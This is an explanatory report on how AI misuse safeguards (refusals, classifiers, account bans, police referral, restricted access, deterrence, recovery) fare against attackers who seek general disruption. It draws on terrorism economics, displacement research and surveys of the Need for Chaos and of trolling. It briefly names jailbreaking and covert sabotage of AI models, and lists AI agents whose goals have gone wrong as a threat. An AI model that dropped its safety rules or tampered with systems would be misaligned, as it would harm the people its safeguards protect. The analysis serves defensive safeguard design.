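# AI safeguards against misusers who seek general disruption

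## Who disruption-seekers are and what safeguards assume about attackers

AI safeguards are measures that developers, governments and other bodies take to stop people from using AI systems to do harm. Examples include a chatbot refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent and a company closing the account of a user who keeps asking. The designer of a safeguard has to picture who will try to get past it. Usually that person wants something specific, such as a ransom, a change of government policy or the death of a named enemy. Such people are fixed-goal attackers, and a safeguard can stop them by blocking the result they want or by making it not worth the effort or risk.

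Disruption-seekers want to cause damage, fear or disorder in general, and care little about whom they hurt or how. They therefore have a great many routes to harm (combinations of target and method) that suit their aims, compared with few for an attacker with a fixed goal.

Both kinds appear in terrorism. Boko Haram, the jihadist group in Nigeria, fights for territory and for its own form of Islamic rule. Its fighters have told interviewers that they use chatbots to improve their operations, according to *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), an analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism. An aim is much harder to find in the cases that Yeo (2026) collected from Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines in *Beyond the salad bar*. The young people in these cases mixed Islamist, far-right, far-left and incel ideas (incels are men who blame women for their own lack of sexual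 partners), often after bullying or a romantic rejection. Yeo proposes that they were drawn to violence first and picked the ideology afterwards to justify it, but only a handful of cases support this.

In cybercrime, a ransomware gang locks a company's files and sells back the key. Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included several juveniles, broke into dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by a US panel of officials and industry experts, describes a group that stole source code and demanded payment but, unlike a ransomware gang, rarely followed up the demand before moving on to someone else. Trolls, who provoke or torment people online, also differ in whether they want a specific target. One might hound a journalist until she closes her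 account and then stop, while another posts taunts under whichever memorial page is drawing attention that evening and finds a new page when moderators lock the first.

A disruption-seeker is someone who would count the damage, or people's reaction to it, as success. This is a better test than indifference to the victim, because a ransomware gang will attack almost any firm that can pay but counts only getting money as success.

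The nearest published description of disruption-seekers comes from PERIL, an American research lab that keeps a database of crimes classed as nihilistic violent extremism (NVE). NVE is the FBI's disputed label for crime driven by hatred of society and a wish for its collapse. PERIL's *How the NVE Tracker Defines NVE* (2026) describes people who act whether or not they expect the act to help any movement bring about change, and whose main rewards are personal meaning, gratification and notoriety. Manemann (2026), in *Eine neue Herausforderung für die Terrorismusbekämpfung*, a study from the German monitoring centre CeMAS, similarly finds that networks of such people use many forms of violence and aim above all to do as much damage as possible. "Disruption-seeker" is a wider term than NVE because it includes hackers and trolls who never physically harm anyone, and it does not require a hatred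 of society.

The two kinds of attacker differ in degree. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought Lapsus$ appeared to work for notoriety, money or amusement at different times, so the same group could look like extortionists at one point and vandals at another. The Com is a loose set of online networks whose members commit hacking, extortion, hoax emergency calls and violence. In a July 2025 notice, the FBI listed their usual motives as financial gain, retaliation, ideology, sexual gratification and notoriety. A member who wants money or revenge may have a definite goal.

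Even the most nihilistic attackers are more selective about their targets than the label suggests. PERIL's *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* (2026) counts 210 plots and attacks since 2014, and schools were the target in 58 of the 87 American cases and 88 of the 123 elsewhere, about seven in ten overall. This selectivity seems to depend on which online communities the attackers are tied to. In PERIL's *True Crime and Gore Networks in NVE Incidents* (2026), which covers a wider range of crimes, 64% of the 47 incidents with ties to online fans of mass killers targeted a school, compared with 18% of the 120 incidents with ties to gore videos. Someone willing to attack any school with any available weapon has many options, but would not necessarily attack a power station instead.

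People also move, or appear to move, along the scale. *Mixed, unclear, unstable extremism* (Tibby, 2026) reports a New Zealand Police study of people whom police had placed in a category of that name because they needed attention but were not a coherent extremist threat. They had no motive in common, and over half left the category within twelve months as new details emerged. Some presumably had a definite aim all along that police had not yet found, which is a reason for caution when an attacker looks aimless.

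### Four motives behind "chaos"

Outsiders tend to use the word "chaos" for at least four different things that disruption-seekers want, and a safeguard that addresses one may not apply to another.

Status is the easiest motive to document. Members of groups such as the Com speak of "clout", the standing they earn within the group through harmful acts that other members can see. The UK's National Crime Agency (2026) says that notoriety and status drive young offenders to take part in such networks, and PERIL describes gore videos as status signalling there, since producing and sharing them can raise a member's rank. Fame among the wider public works in a similar way. Lankford and Silva (2025), in *The psychological and behavioral effects of social isolation on mass shooters*, examined all 123 people who carried out public mass shootings in the United States from 2000 to 2024, and their figures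 show that 32 sought fame. Someone who acts for status gains almost nothing from an act that nobody notices.

People can enjoy cruelty without an audience, although they often have one. In *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, Bertrams and Krispenz (2026) gave 817 people a questionnaire that measures the wish to destroy the existing order. The answers to its seven core items fell into two clusters, and they named one of these enjoyment of destruction. A typical item reads, "I get a kick when natural disasters strike in foreign countries." Someone who agrees with that is expressing pleasure in other people's suffering but no plan.

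The other cluster was about rebuilding. Its sample item describes a fantasy in which a disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. Of the four motives, hope that collapse will bring something better is the closest to a fixed goal, because it includes an intended result. But that result is so large and vague that nearly any damage can seem to serve it, which leaves an attacker free to choose almost any target. Bertrams and Krispenz found the two clusters strongly correlated, so although the motives are conceptually distinct, many people who score high on one also score high on the other.

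Other attackers act out of despair. Lankford and Silva report that 43 of the 123 mass shooters had a history of suicidality unrelated to the attack. *Seasonality of Mass Shooting Events and Deaths by Suicide* cites a 2024 study in which 40.5% of those who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2019 killed themselves or tried to. An attacker who does not expect to survive has no use for money and little reason to fear a trial.

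The mass shooters in these counts are not a sample of disruption-seekers, because some target particular colleagues or a particular religious group, and 36 of the 123 had extreme ideological interests. The counts also overlap. Socially isolated shooters were more likely than the rest to seek fame (38% against 16%) and to have been suicidal before (48% against 24%). That fits Yeo's account, in which a young person first loses the sense of mattering and then meets an online community that offers violence as the way to get it back, and in such a case despair and the desire for status are hard to separate.

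### Planning from the attacker's objective

A threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, what they want and how they would do it. Defenders use threat models to decide what to test and where to spend money. In two recent threat models for AI, the attacker's aim comes in early in the process.

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) list 19 attacker objectives in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, and call them the "why" behind attacks and the foundation for threat modeling. They assign each of 40 techniques to one objective and list 112 more specific variants of those techniques. A company starts by ranking the objectives by the danger each poses to its business, and uses the ranking to plan its defences. For example, if it fears that someone will intercept or forge messages between its AI system and its customers, it tests the techniques listed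 under the objective Communication Compromise.

Cisco's list of 19 attacker objectives does not include damage for its own sake. The nearest entries are Sabotage / Integrity Degradation, which covers corrupting a system's reasoning, memory or data, and Availability Abuse, which includes overloading a system until it stops working. Several others, such as Jailbreak (getting a model to drop its safety rules) and Persistence (keeping a foothold inside a system), are steps toward other goals. The list would still cover most of what a disruption-seeker might do to an AI system, because the acts are the same whatever the motive, and Chang and colleagues note that one technique can serve several objectives. But a company would find it harder to rank its assets by how likely they are to be targeted, because it can guess which ones a thief would want most but has much less to go on when an attacker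 would be content with any of them.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) is a report on secret tampering with AI models, whether to make them perform badly or to make them serve someone else's interests. It profiles four threats (nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations and AI agents whose goals have gone wrong) and records for each the motivation, technical skill, resource limits, means of access and consequences of getting caught. It describes terrorists as wanting to advance a political agenda, hold territory or survive American military operations. Banerjee and Aarne leave cybercriminals off the list of leading candidates because tampering would earn them little compared with ransomware or stealing a model. They consider one way to profit, biasing the models that investors rely on and trading ahead of the effect, but judge it too difficult for the likely return.

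Omitting this kind of tampering because it pays poorly makes sense for criminals who weigh cost against profit, but that reasoning reveals little about a group like Lapsus$, which rarely bothered to collect payment. The omission may still be right, since such tampering takes skills that few amateurs have. The closest thing to a disruption-seeker in the report is the employee with a personal grievance, one of several types in the insider profile.

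### The families of safeguard

Safeguards against AI misuse fall into seven broad categories. When a safeguard blocks one route, the attacker may give up or switch to another target, method or AI model. The share of would-be attackers who give up is called attrition, and switching is called substitution. The design of a safeguard depends heavily on which response the designer expects.

*Refusals and classifiers* act on the conversation itself. In a refusal, the AI model declines a request. A classifier is a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful content. Both are forms of capability denial, which means keeping knowledge, tools or materials from an attacker, and both depend on someone's prior idea of what a harmful exchange looks like. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), a two-part article from a research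 network on online extremism, shows how much harmful content can vary in appearance. Jihadists mostly leave gore out of their AI-generated images because it can set off moderation systems, while extreme-right users put mass killers into cute or banal scenes. In the second part, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) argue that many moderation rules miss such differences because they centre on obvious names and slogans, or on a narrow set of harms such as weapons and attack planning.

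In *account monitoring and bans*, a company watches for worrying patterns across many of a user's conversations and closes the accounts it judges dangerous. Czerwinsky and Macdonald want AI labs and social media platforms to share warning signs through a common channel. In *referral to police*, the company passes what it knows to the authorities, who can visit, search or arrest the user. Both measures rely heavily on leakage, in which an attacker reveals the intention to do harm to other people or to a chatbot before the act.

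*Restricted access* means a developer offers its strongest models, or their riskiest functions, only to customers it has vetted. *Control of materials* means sellers and regulators limit who can buy ingredients for explosives, dangerous pathogens or made-to-order DNA.

*The threat of punishment* is a safeguard that many threat models assume without much comment. Banerjee and Aarne's, for example, includes entries on what each attacker risks if caught. The Cyber Safety Review Board worried that light penalties for juveniles may encourage young hackers to offend again, which assumes that young hackers take penalties into account.

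*Repair and recovery* measures limit the harm if an attack succeeds. They include backups, spare equipment, emergency medicine and rehearsed plans. The Board found that, among the organisations that Lapsus$ and similar groups attacked, those that had an established response plan and followed it suffered significantly less.

| Safeguard | What it assumes about the attacker's aim | What it assumes about the attacker's situation |
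|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | The plan needs a particular piece of help, and the request for it looks harmful | No other source, such as an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run unsupervised), offers the same help |
| Account monitoring and bans | The intention shows in what the user types over time | A new account or a rival service is hard to get or not worth the trouble |
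| Referral to police | The intention is clear enough for police to act on | The company can identify the user, and time remains before the act |
| Restricted access | The harm requires the strongest models | The attacker cannot pass the vetting or borrow the access of someone who has |
| Threat of punishment | The gain from the act is worth less than freedom or life | The attacker expects to be caught and thinks ahead |
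| Control of materials | The chosen method needs something scarce | The attacker cannot steal, make or replace it |
| Repair and recovery | Almost nothing, though lasting damage matters more to the attacker than a moment of fear or attention | The attacker cannot strike faster than defenders repair, or destroy the means of repair |

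## What theory predicts when an attacker will accept any target

Economists who study terrorism model an attacker as someone who uses limited time, money and people where they achieve the most. They predict that when one kind of attack gets harder, the attacker will do more of the other kinds, which are now easier by comparison. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990) stated this prediction early on in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, noting that skyjackings fell and other kinds of hostage-taking rose after airports introduced metal detectors. The theory calls such attackers rational, which means only that they respond to the resources an attack takes and its chance of success, whatever their aims.

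Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, give a recent version of the theory. A terrorist group has resources $L$ to divide between attacks on two countries, A and B, and chooses the split that maximises its payoff:

$$V = \theta_A\gamma_A f_A(l_A) + \theta_B\gamma_B f_B(l_B), \qquad l_A + l_B = L$$

Here $l$ is what the group spends on attacking a country, and $f$ turns that spending into attacks, with diminishing returns. The factor $\gamma$ shrinks as the country's defences improve, and $\theta$ is the value the group places on an attack there. If A improves its defences, $\gamma_A$ falls and the group moves resources to B. If governments seize the group's money or arrest its members, $L$ falls and both countries face fewer attacks.

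Fixed-goal attackers and disruption-seekers differ in $\theta$. For a fixed-goal attacker, it is close to zero everywhere except at one target, so no other target is worth attacking. A disruption-seeker has a roughly equal $\theta$ across targets and shifts toward whichever is least protected. The equation does not depend on the attacker's objective being political, although Bandyopadhyay and Sandler define terrorism as violence with a political objective, which would exclude most disruption-seekers.

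Situational crime prevention, a theory from criminology, focuses on reducing the opportunities for crime instead of changing the people who commit it. In *Outsmarting the Terrorists*, Clarke and Newman apply it to terrorism and want governments to protect vulnerable targets, control weapons and tools, and remove the everyday conditions that make attacks possible. In *Situational Crime Prevention and the Control of Terrorism* (2007), they add that each form of attack needs its own analysis because each depends on different opportunities.

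Police who use this approach rank targets with a checklist called EVIL DONE, which appears in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *All Terrorism Is Local*. The letters stand for exposed, vital, iconic, legitimate, destructible, occupied, near and easy. "Vital", "iconic" and "legitimate" matter mostly to an attacker with a message or a cause. The other five describe how easily anyone could harm a target, so they should predict a disruption-seeker's choices too. Nihilistic attacks are heavily concentrated on schools, which fits the list fairly well because schools are near and occupied, and are also iconic to admirers of earlier school shooters.

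### A model with three routes

Suppose an attacker can choose among three routes, with expected harms of 100, 60 and 20 on an arbitrary scale. Expected harm is the damage a route would do if it worked, multiplied by the chance that it works. The attacker knows these values, will make one attempt and wants to do as much harm as possible, so they choose the first route. A safeguard then closes that route completely.

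Suppose a safeguard blocks a route that would cause 100 units of harm, and the next route would cause 60. If the attacker was fixed on the blocked route, the safeguard prevents all of the harm. An indifferent attacker, who will accept any target, takes the next route instead, so harm falls by only 40%. But some people may give up when they meet the obstacle. If half of the indifferent attackers do, average harm falls to 30, a cut of 70%.

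In general, if the best route is worth $h_1$, the next best is worth $h_2$, and a share $q$ of attackers quit, then the block prevents

$$h_1 - (1-q)h_2 = (h_1 - h_2) + q\,h_2$$

The first term on the right is the gap between the two routes, and the second is the gain from attrition. When the next route is nearly as good, almost all the benefit comes from attrition. If the routes are worth 100 and 99 units of harm, blocking the first prevents 1 unit when all the attackers switch to the second, and 50.5 units when half of them quit instead. A disruption-seeker who would be satisfied with ordinary violence usually has many routes that are about equally good.

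| Routes closed | Harm from an attacker fixed on the 100 route | Harm from an indifferent attacker who never gives up | Average harm if half of indifferent attackers give up at each obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 only | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 60 only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 and 60 | 0 | 20 | 5 |

Closing only the 60 route prevents no harm, because nobody was going to use it. Once the 100 route is closed, closing the 60 route prevents another 40 units of harm from attackers who never give up, as much as closing the 100 route did. A defender who assessed each safeguard separately would wrongly discard the second. The 5 in the bottom row is probably too low, since people who persist past one obstacle are likely to be the more determined ones. If none of them quit at the second obstacle, the figure would be 10.

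Real safeguards can also fail, but most mathematical work on protecting networks assumes that a protected component cannot. *A Successive Refinement Algorithm for Tri-Level Stochastic Defender-Attacker Problems* (2024) calls this assumption reasonable for many applications, because an attacker facing strong protection does better by attacking something unprotected. By the same reasoning, strengthening one safeguard against an indifferent attacker helps only up to a point. A safeguard that cuts the chance of success on the 100 route by 40% reduces its expected harm to 60. A slightly stronger safeguard sends a well-informed indifferent attacker elsewhere, and strengthening it further prevents no more harm from that person until someone defends the 60 route as well. If the attacker is fixed on the 100 route, each further improvement still reduces the expected harm.

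Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, reached a similar result for a defender dividing a limited budget among sites. The defender should concentrate on the sites where spending has the most effect if the danger comes from chance, but should spread the money to reduce the worst potential damage if an adversary chooses where to strike. Extra protection on an already well-protected route still has some value, because some attackers will misjudge the defences and waste time there, but defenders should not base a budget on such mistakes.

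AI developers need to estimate attrition too, and one proposal for doing so considers a single route. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, sketch how a developer could argue that an AI assistant's misuse risk is below a set level. They calculate the yearly risk as

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of serious attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from a successful one, $p(t)$ is the chance of success after spending time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards act by causing delay. Suppose a plan takes ten weeks with an unguarded assistant, and getting past the safeguards adds six. An attacker then needs sixteen weeks to reach the chance of success that used to take ten, and many will lose patience before that.

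The equation leaves out what those people do next. It fixes the number of attempts, and the argument requires that the assistant add significant risk through only one pathway. This is mostly defensible for Clymer and colleagues' purpose, which is to estimate how much harm the assistant adds. Someone who abandons the assistant and picks up a knife could have done that anyway. But the estimate is too low if the person's second choice also relies on the assistant. They acknowledge that it is hard to assemble a representative set of harmful requests for testing when there are many routes to harm. They suggest testing requests that are unusually easy or close to harmless uses, in the hope that safeguards that work on those will work on the rest of the category.

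### Why the worst routes are still worth closing

Closing the most dangerous routes limits the harm an attacker can do, even one who will simply use another route. After the 100 route closes, nobody can do more than 60 units of expected harm in one attempt, whatever their motive. This cap matters most when the worst route is far more harmful than the next. If there were a fourth route with 10,000 units of expected harm, such as releasing an engineered pathogen, closing it would cut the harm from an indifferent attacker by 99%, even if every such attacker moved to the 100 route.

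Sandler (2003) argues in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* that guarding landmarks and public buildings will lead terrorists to look for a less-watched target, but the spending is still worthwhile if fewer people die there and the target has less symbolic value. By the same reasoning, an AI's refusal to help with pathogens or nerve agents is worthwhile against disruption-seekers even though they can still use knives and cars, while refusing to explain one of a hundred similar ways to start a fire does little unless it makes people give up.

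The cap depends on closing the most harmful routes first, because attackers do not always rank routes by harm. Suppose someone prefers the 20 route because it attracts the most attention, and would otherwise choose the 100 route. Closing the 20 route would raise the harm from 20 to 100. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note a real example of such a shift, in which the kidnappings that terrorists turned to after the metal detectors caused more casualties than skyjackings had. Closing the 100 route first cannot backfire in this way, since every alternative is less harmful.

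However, a cap on each attack does not limit the yearly total, because an attacker who cannot carry out one large attack may have the time and money for several small ones. Attackers also find new routes. Sandler describes hijackers who got past metal detectors with plastic guns and bottles of flammable liquid, and notes that news coverage lets other terrorists copy such inventions quickly. Defenders therefore have to keep the cap up to date, and it works only if they have correctly identified the worst routes.

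### Denial and punishment

A block can also prevent harm by discouraging people who hear about it from trying. The political scientist Glenn Snyder called this deterrence by denial, and distinguished it from deterrence by punishment. In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) explain that denying terrorists means hardening targets until an attack no longer seems worth attempting, while punishing them means threatening to harm something they value. Many AI safeguards are forms of denial. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, says its misuse measures aim to make access to dangerous capabilities "difficult or unappealing".

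Punishment adds one condition to the model. The attacker goes ahead only if $v > pF$, where $v$ is the value of the best open route to the attacker, $p$ is the chance of getting caught, and $F$ is what the attacker would lose if caught. If the route is worth 60 and the chance of getting caught is one half, punishment deters the attacker only if $F$ is at least 120.

For someone who expects to die in the attack, $F$ is close to zero, so doubling the prison sentence or the chance of arrest still leaves $pF$ close to zero. For someone who wants to be famous, a public trial may be a reward, which would make $F$ negative. Neither kind of attacker was rare among the mass shooters whom Lankford and Silva studied. *The Ecology of Terror Defense* (Keohane and Zeckhauser, 2003) makes the same point about terrorist organisations, whose members may welcome martyrdom and which value their camps and weapons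 mostly as means of attack.

Sandler goes further and describes suicide attackers as being at a "corner solution", an extreme choice that small changes in cost or risk do not affect. In his view, even reducing their chance of success will not change their minds, and governments have to capture or kill them. But this applies only to deterrence. A locked door can stop an attacker it did not deter, and a chatbot's refusal can leave someone without a working recipe no matter how little they fear death. The threat of punishment prevents an attack only if it changes the attacker's decision, although an arrest made in time also prevents one.

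In 1984 the United States raised the penalties for hostage-taking and for attacks on aircraft, and Sandler cites statistical studies that found no effect on terrorism against American targets. He offers three explanations: most of these attacks took place abroad, the United States rarely captured the attackers, and some of them were ready to die. Only the last is about motive, so the result is weak evidence about how tougher penalties would affect a teenager who lives with his parents in a country where the police can easily reach him.

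Trager and Zagorcheva think that pessimism about deterring terrorists has gone too far. People who are prepared to die may still care about what happens to their cause after their death. Trager and Zagorcheva see deterrence as a kind of bargain that combines a threat with an offer of something better if the other side holds back. In the southern Philippines, they argue, the best way to keep the Moro Islamic Liberation Front from working with al-Qaida was to grant some of its political goals and make clear that it could lose those gains.

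A disruption-seeker usually has no political cause. If the attacker's only goal is damage, their preferences are exactly opposed to everyone else's, and Trager and Zagorcheva accept that deterrence is then impossible. But few people want only damage. Those who act for clout have an audience and a position in a group, and they can lose both. *Counter-terrorism as crime prevention* (Bjørgo, 2016) lists reducing the benefits of an attack as a separate mechanism from deterrence, and reducing them may be more promising than deterrence for this kind of attacker.

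In Sandler's account, a suicide attack appeals to someone who values it at least as much as their current life. Making that life more bearable could therefore change a despairing attacker's decision when no threat would. Trager and Zagorcheva expect supporters of terrorist groups to be less motivated than the attackers, and so easier to deter, especially early in the preparations.

### Habits, skills and giving up

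The model's most doubtful assumption is that an attacker can move to the next-best route without added difficulty. Criminologists call this kind of switch displacement, and have argued for decades about how easily it happens. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, a guide for police, lists five kinds, in which an offender changes the place, time, target, method or type of crime. Barnes describes an older "hydraulic" view, in which offenders are almost compelled to commit crimes and will nearly always find another when police block the first. Supporters of situational crime prevention reply that many offenders respond to temptation and commit fewer crimes when easy opportunities disappear.

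The research mostly supports them. Hesseling, in *Displacement*, reviewed 55 studies of displacement from around the world. According to the guide, 22 found none, and the other 33 found that only some of the prevented crime had moved. In one case, police closed streets and increased patrols in Finsbury Park, an area of London known for prostitution. The researchers found little sign that the women had moved nearby. Many had taken up the work because it was a relatively easy way to earn a living, and seem to have stopped when it no longer was.

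Disruption-seekers may not behave like this. The guide's examples are crimes such as burglary, cheque fraud, robbery and street drug dealing, where the offender mostly wants money and can often do without the crime. Displacement is also hard to measure. A researcher who looks for extra burglaries in the next street will miss a burglar who has turned to fraud, and Hesseling reports that some criminologists doubt anyone can establish the full extent of displacement. It is even harder to measure when attackers will accept almost any target, because researchers have more places to look. Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala (2018), in *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, reviewed ten years of research and found much support for the approach, but said displacement still needed fuller study.

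The model can easily include habits and skills as switching costs. Suppose that learning the 60 route would take effort equivalent to 50 units, while the 20 route is familiar and would take only 5. After subtracting that effort, the 60 route is worth 10 to the attacker and the 20 route is worth 15. With the 100 route closed, the attacker chooses the 20 route, and harm falls by 80% instead of 40%. If every alternative takes more effort than it is worth, the attacker gives up. Switching costs can therefore explain both attrition and limited substitution, and a safeguard prevents more harm when attackers find change difficult.

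Hesseling's review suggests that offenders are most likely to switch when the alternative is familiar or resembles the original crime. For someone refused by a chatbot, the most similar alternatives are to reword the request or ask another AI model, which may succeed because models differ in what they refuse. Even a fixed-goal attacker can do this, since the target stays the same. Switching weapons takes more effort, and switching from hacking to physical violence takes far more. A capable chatbot could make some of these larger changes easier by teaching unfamiliar methods. If so, studies of burglars and drug dealers would underestimate how readily its users switch.

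Crime totals alone may not be enough to tell which kind of attacker a safeguard has blocked. In the three-route model, a 70% fall in harm could mean either that all the attackers were indifferent and half of them gave up, or that half were fixed on the closed route and the rest switched to the next one. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about individual attackers, including what they wanted and what they did after being blocked.

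## Surveys of people who want chaos and people who troll

Surveys can show how many people want general destruction and what they hope to get from it. Political scientists have measured the wish to tear down the social order, and psychologists have studied the personalities of people who troll. Their respondents are members of the public, students and people paid to take surveys online, so the results describe the population that disruption-seekers come from much better than they describe the few who attack.

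### The Need for Chaos scale

In *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) define the Need for Chaos as a wish to start afresh by destroying the established order. They expected to find it in people who crave status but feel pushed aside by society, since such people might do better in a free-for-all than by slowly working their way up. They tested this in eight American surveys between 2018 and 2022, with 10,921 respondents in total.

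People rate the scale's seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some are about society, such as "I think society should be burned to the ground." Others are about destruction in general, such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things."

Most people reject these statements. When Petersen and colleagues converted the scores from their first survey to a scale from 0 to 1, the mean was 0.17, about what someone would get by answering 2 every time. A small minority scored much higher. Press coverage can make the mood look more widespread. Columbia Journalism Review's *Chaos Theory* reported that 40% of respondents "did not disagree" with a statement about letting political and social institutions burn, but that figure includes people who gave a neutral answer.

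Petersen and colleagues then showed respondents political rumours circulating online. Some were damaging to Democrats, such as a story that Barack Obama was running a "shadow government" to bring down President Trump. Others were damaging to Republicans, such as a claim that their tax bill stopped Medicare from covering cancer treatment. For each standard deviation increase in Need for Chaos (0.22 in the first survey), people's willingness to share the rumours rose by about ten points on a 100-point scale, and their belief in them by about seven. The effect on sharing ranged from 4 to 19 points across surveys.

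People with a high Need for Chaos were willing to share rumours about both parties, including their own. In one survey, Petersen and colleagues asked people why they would share a rumour. Among those with the lowest Need for Chaos, Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed by about 35 points. A Republican might share a story about Democrats to rally people against corrupt Democrats, while a Democrat might share the same story to show that Republicans were spreading lies. This gap shrank as Need for Chaos rose, and at the top of the scale supporters of both parties were equally eager to use the rumours against both.

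This is the closest survey evidence to the indifferent attacker in the economic models, who values every target about equally. But these respondents were choosing only between two groups of politicians, and sharing a rumour takes one click. Someone willing to smear either party might still have no interest in harming a school or a power station.

Another survey compared four reasons for sharing rumours. People with a higher Need for Chaos were more likely to say that a rumour would help mobilise others against groups they disliked, or that it would amuse their friends. They were less likely to say they had picked the rumours closest to the truth, and no more likely to mention how much the story would matter if it were true. The differences were small, at three or four points per standard deviation, but they suggest that fact-checking would do little to discourage these people. Both reasons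 they favoured depend on other people's reactions, as clout does.

The surveys partly support the theory about status. Need for Chaos was higher among people who would take risks to gain status, but this link disappeared among those who did not feel lonely or who placed themselves at the top of society. In a survey of 2,163 white and Black Americans, feeling that one was personally losing one's place in society predicted Need for Chaos better than feeling that one's group was losing its place. Average scores differed only slightly by race and gender, from 0.22 among white women to 0.30 among Black men.

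Bertrams and Krispenz tested a German version of the scale and found weaker support. On the seven core items, the correlation between Need for Chaos and people's rating of their own social status was only −0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The correlation with self-control was stronger, at −0.27, meaning people with less self-control tended to have a higher Need for Chaos.

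### Rebuilding or destruction

People with the same score can want quite different things. Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues (2021), in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, gave the scale to 12,250 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They used a statistical method to sort respondents by their pattern of answers, and settled on four groups. The table gives each group's share of respondents in each country and its average answer to two of the statements, on the scale from 1 to 7.

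| Group | "Tear them down and start over" (about institutions) | "Destroying beautiful things" | US | UK | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Chaos | 2.26 | 1.07 | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| Rebuilders | 4.34 | 1.29 | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Medium Chaos | 3.92 | 4.14 | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| High Chaos | 5.69 | 6.57 | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% |

Rebuilders had some sympathy for tearing down institutions but almost none for destroying things for pleasure. They outnumbered the High Chaos group in every country surveyed except Canada. Together, the two groups made up 15% to 19% of each country's respondents. Arceneaux and colleagues find it reassuring that many of these people seem to imagine rebuilding society without violence.

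That reading may understate the risk from Rebuilders and overstate their number. None of the seven statements is about whether the respondent would use violence, and Rebuilders in the US and UK were slightly more willing than the Low Chaos group to join an illegal protest. But Rebuilders' average answers to the four statements about starting over ranged from 3.5 to 4.4, where 4 is neutral. Many of them may think politics is broken and would not object strongly to a drastic remedy.

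The High Chaos group is closer to the disruption-seeker. Its members agreed most strongly with the statement about destroying beautiful things, and Arceneaux and colleagues describe them as nihilists. Like the Rebuilders, they were more often men and more often young. They also leaned to the political right, but this may not hold everywhere, since Bertrams and Krispenz found no link between Need for Chaos and conservatism among German speakers.

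### Sadism and trolling

Trolls also often cause trouble for its own sake. *Trolls just want to have fun* (Buckels, Trapnell and Paulhus, 2014) defines trolling as deceptive, destructive or disruptive behaviour online with no apparent practical purpose. The researchers first asked Americans what they most enjoyed doing when commenting on websites. Of all respondents, 5.6% chose trolling, which was about one in ten of those who commented at all.

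Their second study measured trolling with four statements, including "I have sent people to shock websites for the lulz" ("lulz" means laughs at someone else's expense). The 797 respondents also filled in questionnaires on four unpleasant traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: sadism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a manipulative, calculating style) and narcissism. Sadism here means everyday enjoyment of other people's pain, not a psychiatric diagnosis. Its correlation with trolling was 0.68, compared with 0.55 for psychopathy and 0.18 for narcissism. Sadism did not correlate significantly with enjoying online chat or debate.

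Buckels and colleagues argue that sadists troll because they enjoy it. Among people who posted comments, the link between sadism and trolling fell by nearly half once the analysis accounted for how much they enjoyed trolling. In a follow-up, Buckels, Trapnell and colleagues (2018) found that sadism and trolling were both associated with taking pleasure in harm and also playing it down.

The 0.68 correlation is probably too high, partly because the questionnaires overlap. For example, the trolling questions ask about spoiling other people's video games, and the sadism questions ask about playing the villain and torturing characters in games. Hidalgo-Fuentes, González-Pérez and Martínez-Álvarez (2025), in *Relationship Between Online Trolling and Dark Tetrad Personality Traits*, combined 24 articles from 11 countries, with 14,044 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.49 between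 trolling and sadism. The correlations for the other traits were 0.43 for psychopathy, 0.31 for Machiavellianism and 0.20 for narcissism.

The order of the traits has therefore held up well, but the size of the link depends on the questionnaire. Studies using the sadism questionnaire from the 2014 work averaged 0.60, and those using the most common alternative averaged 0.44. Hidalgo-Fuentes and colleagues also rated more than half of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Even if 0.49 is accurate, sadism accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how much people say they troll.

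Trolling's weak link with narcissism may matter as much for safeguards as its strong link with sadism, because it suggests that many trolls want the victim's distress more than admiration. If so, hiding a troll's posts from the public would remove little of the reward as long as the victim still saw them and reacted.

### Agreement, jokes and cause

Agreeing with any of the seven Need for Chaos statements raises the score, and some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content. Petersen and colleagues checked for this by adding two statements in favour of order, for which agreement lowers the score. The spread of scores hardly changed. But a person can dislike talk of law and order without wanting destruction, and Bertrams and Krispenz found that the two added statements were only weakly related to the other seven. They suspect that the two measure something else.

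The four-country results may have the same problem. Americans in the High Chaos group agreed more than those in the Low Chaos group both that all immigration should stop and that the death penalty is never justified. Few political outlooks combine those two positions. Some of these respondents may hold unusual views, but people who agree with every survey statement would also produce this pattern.

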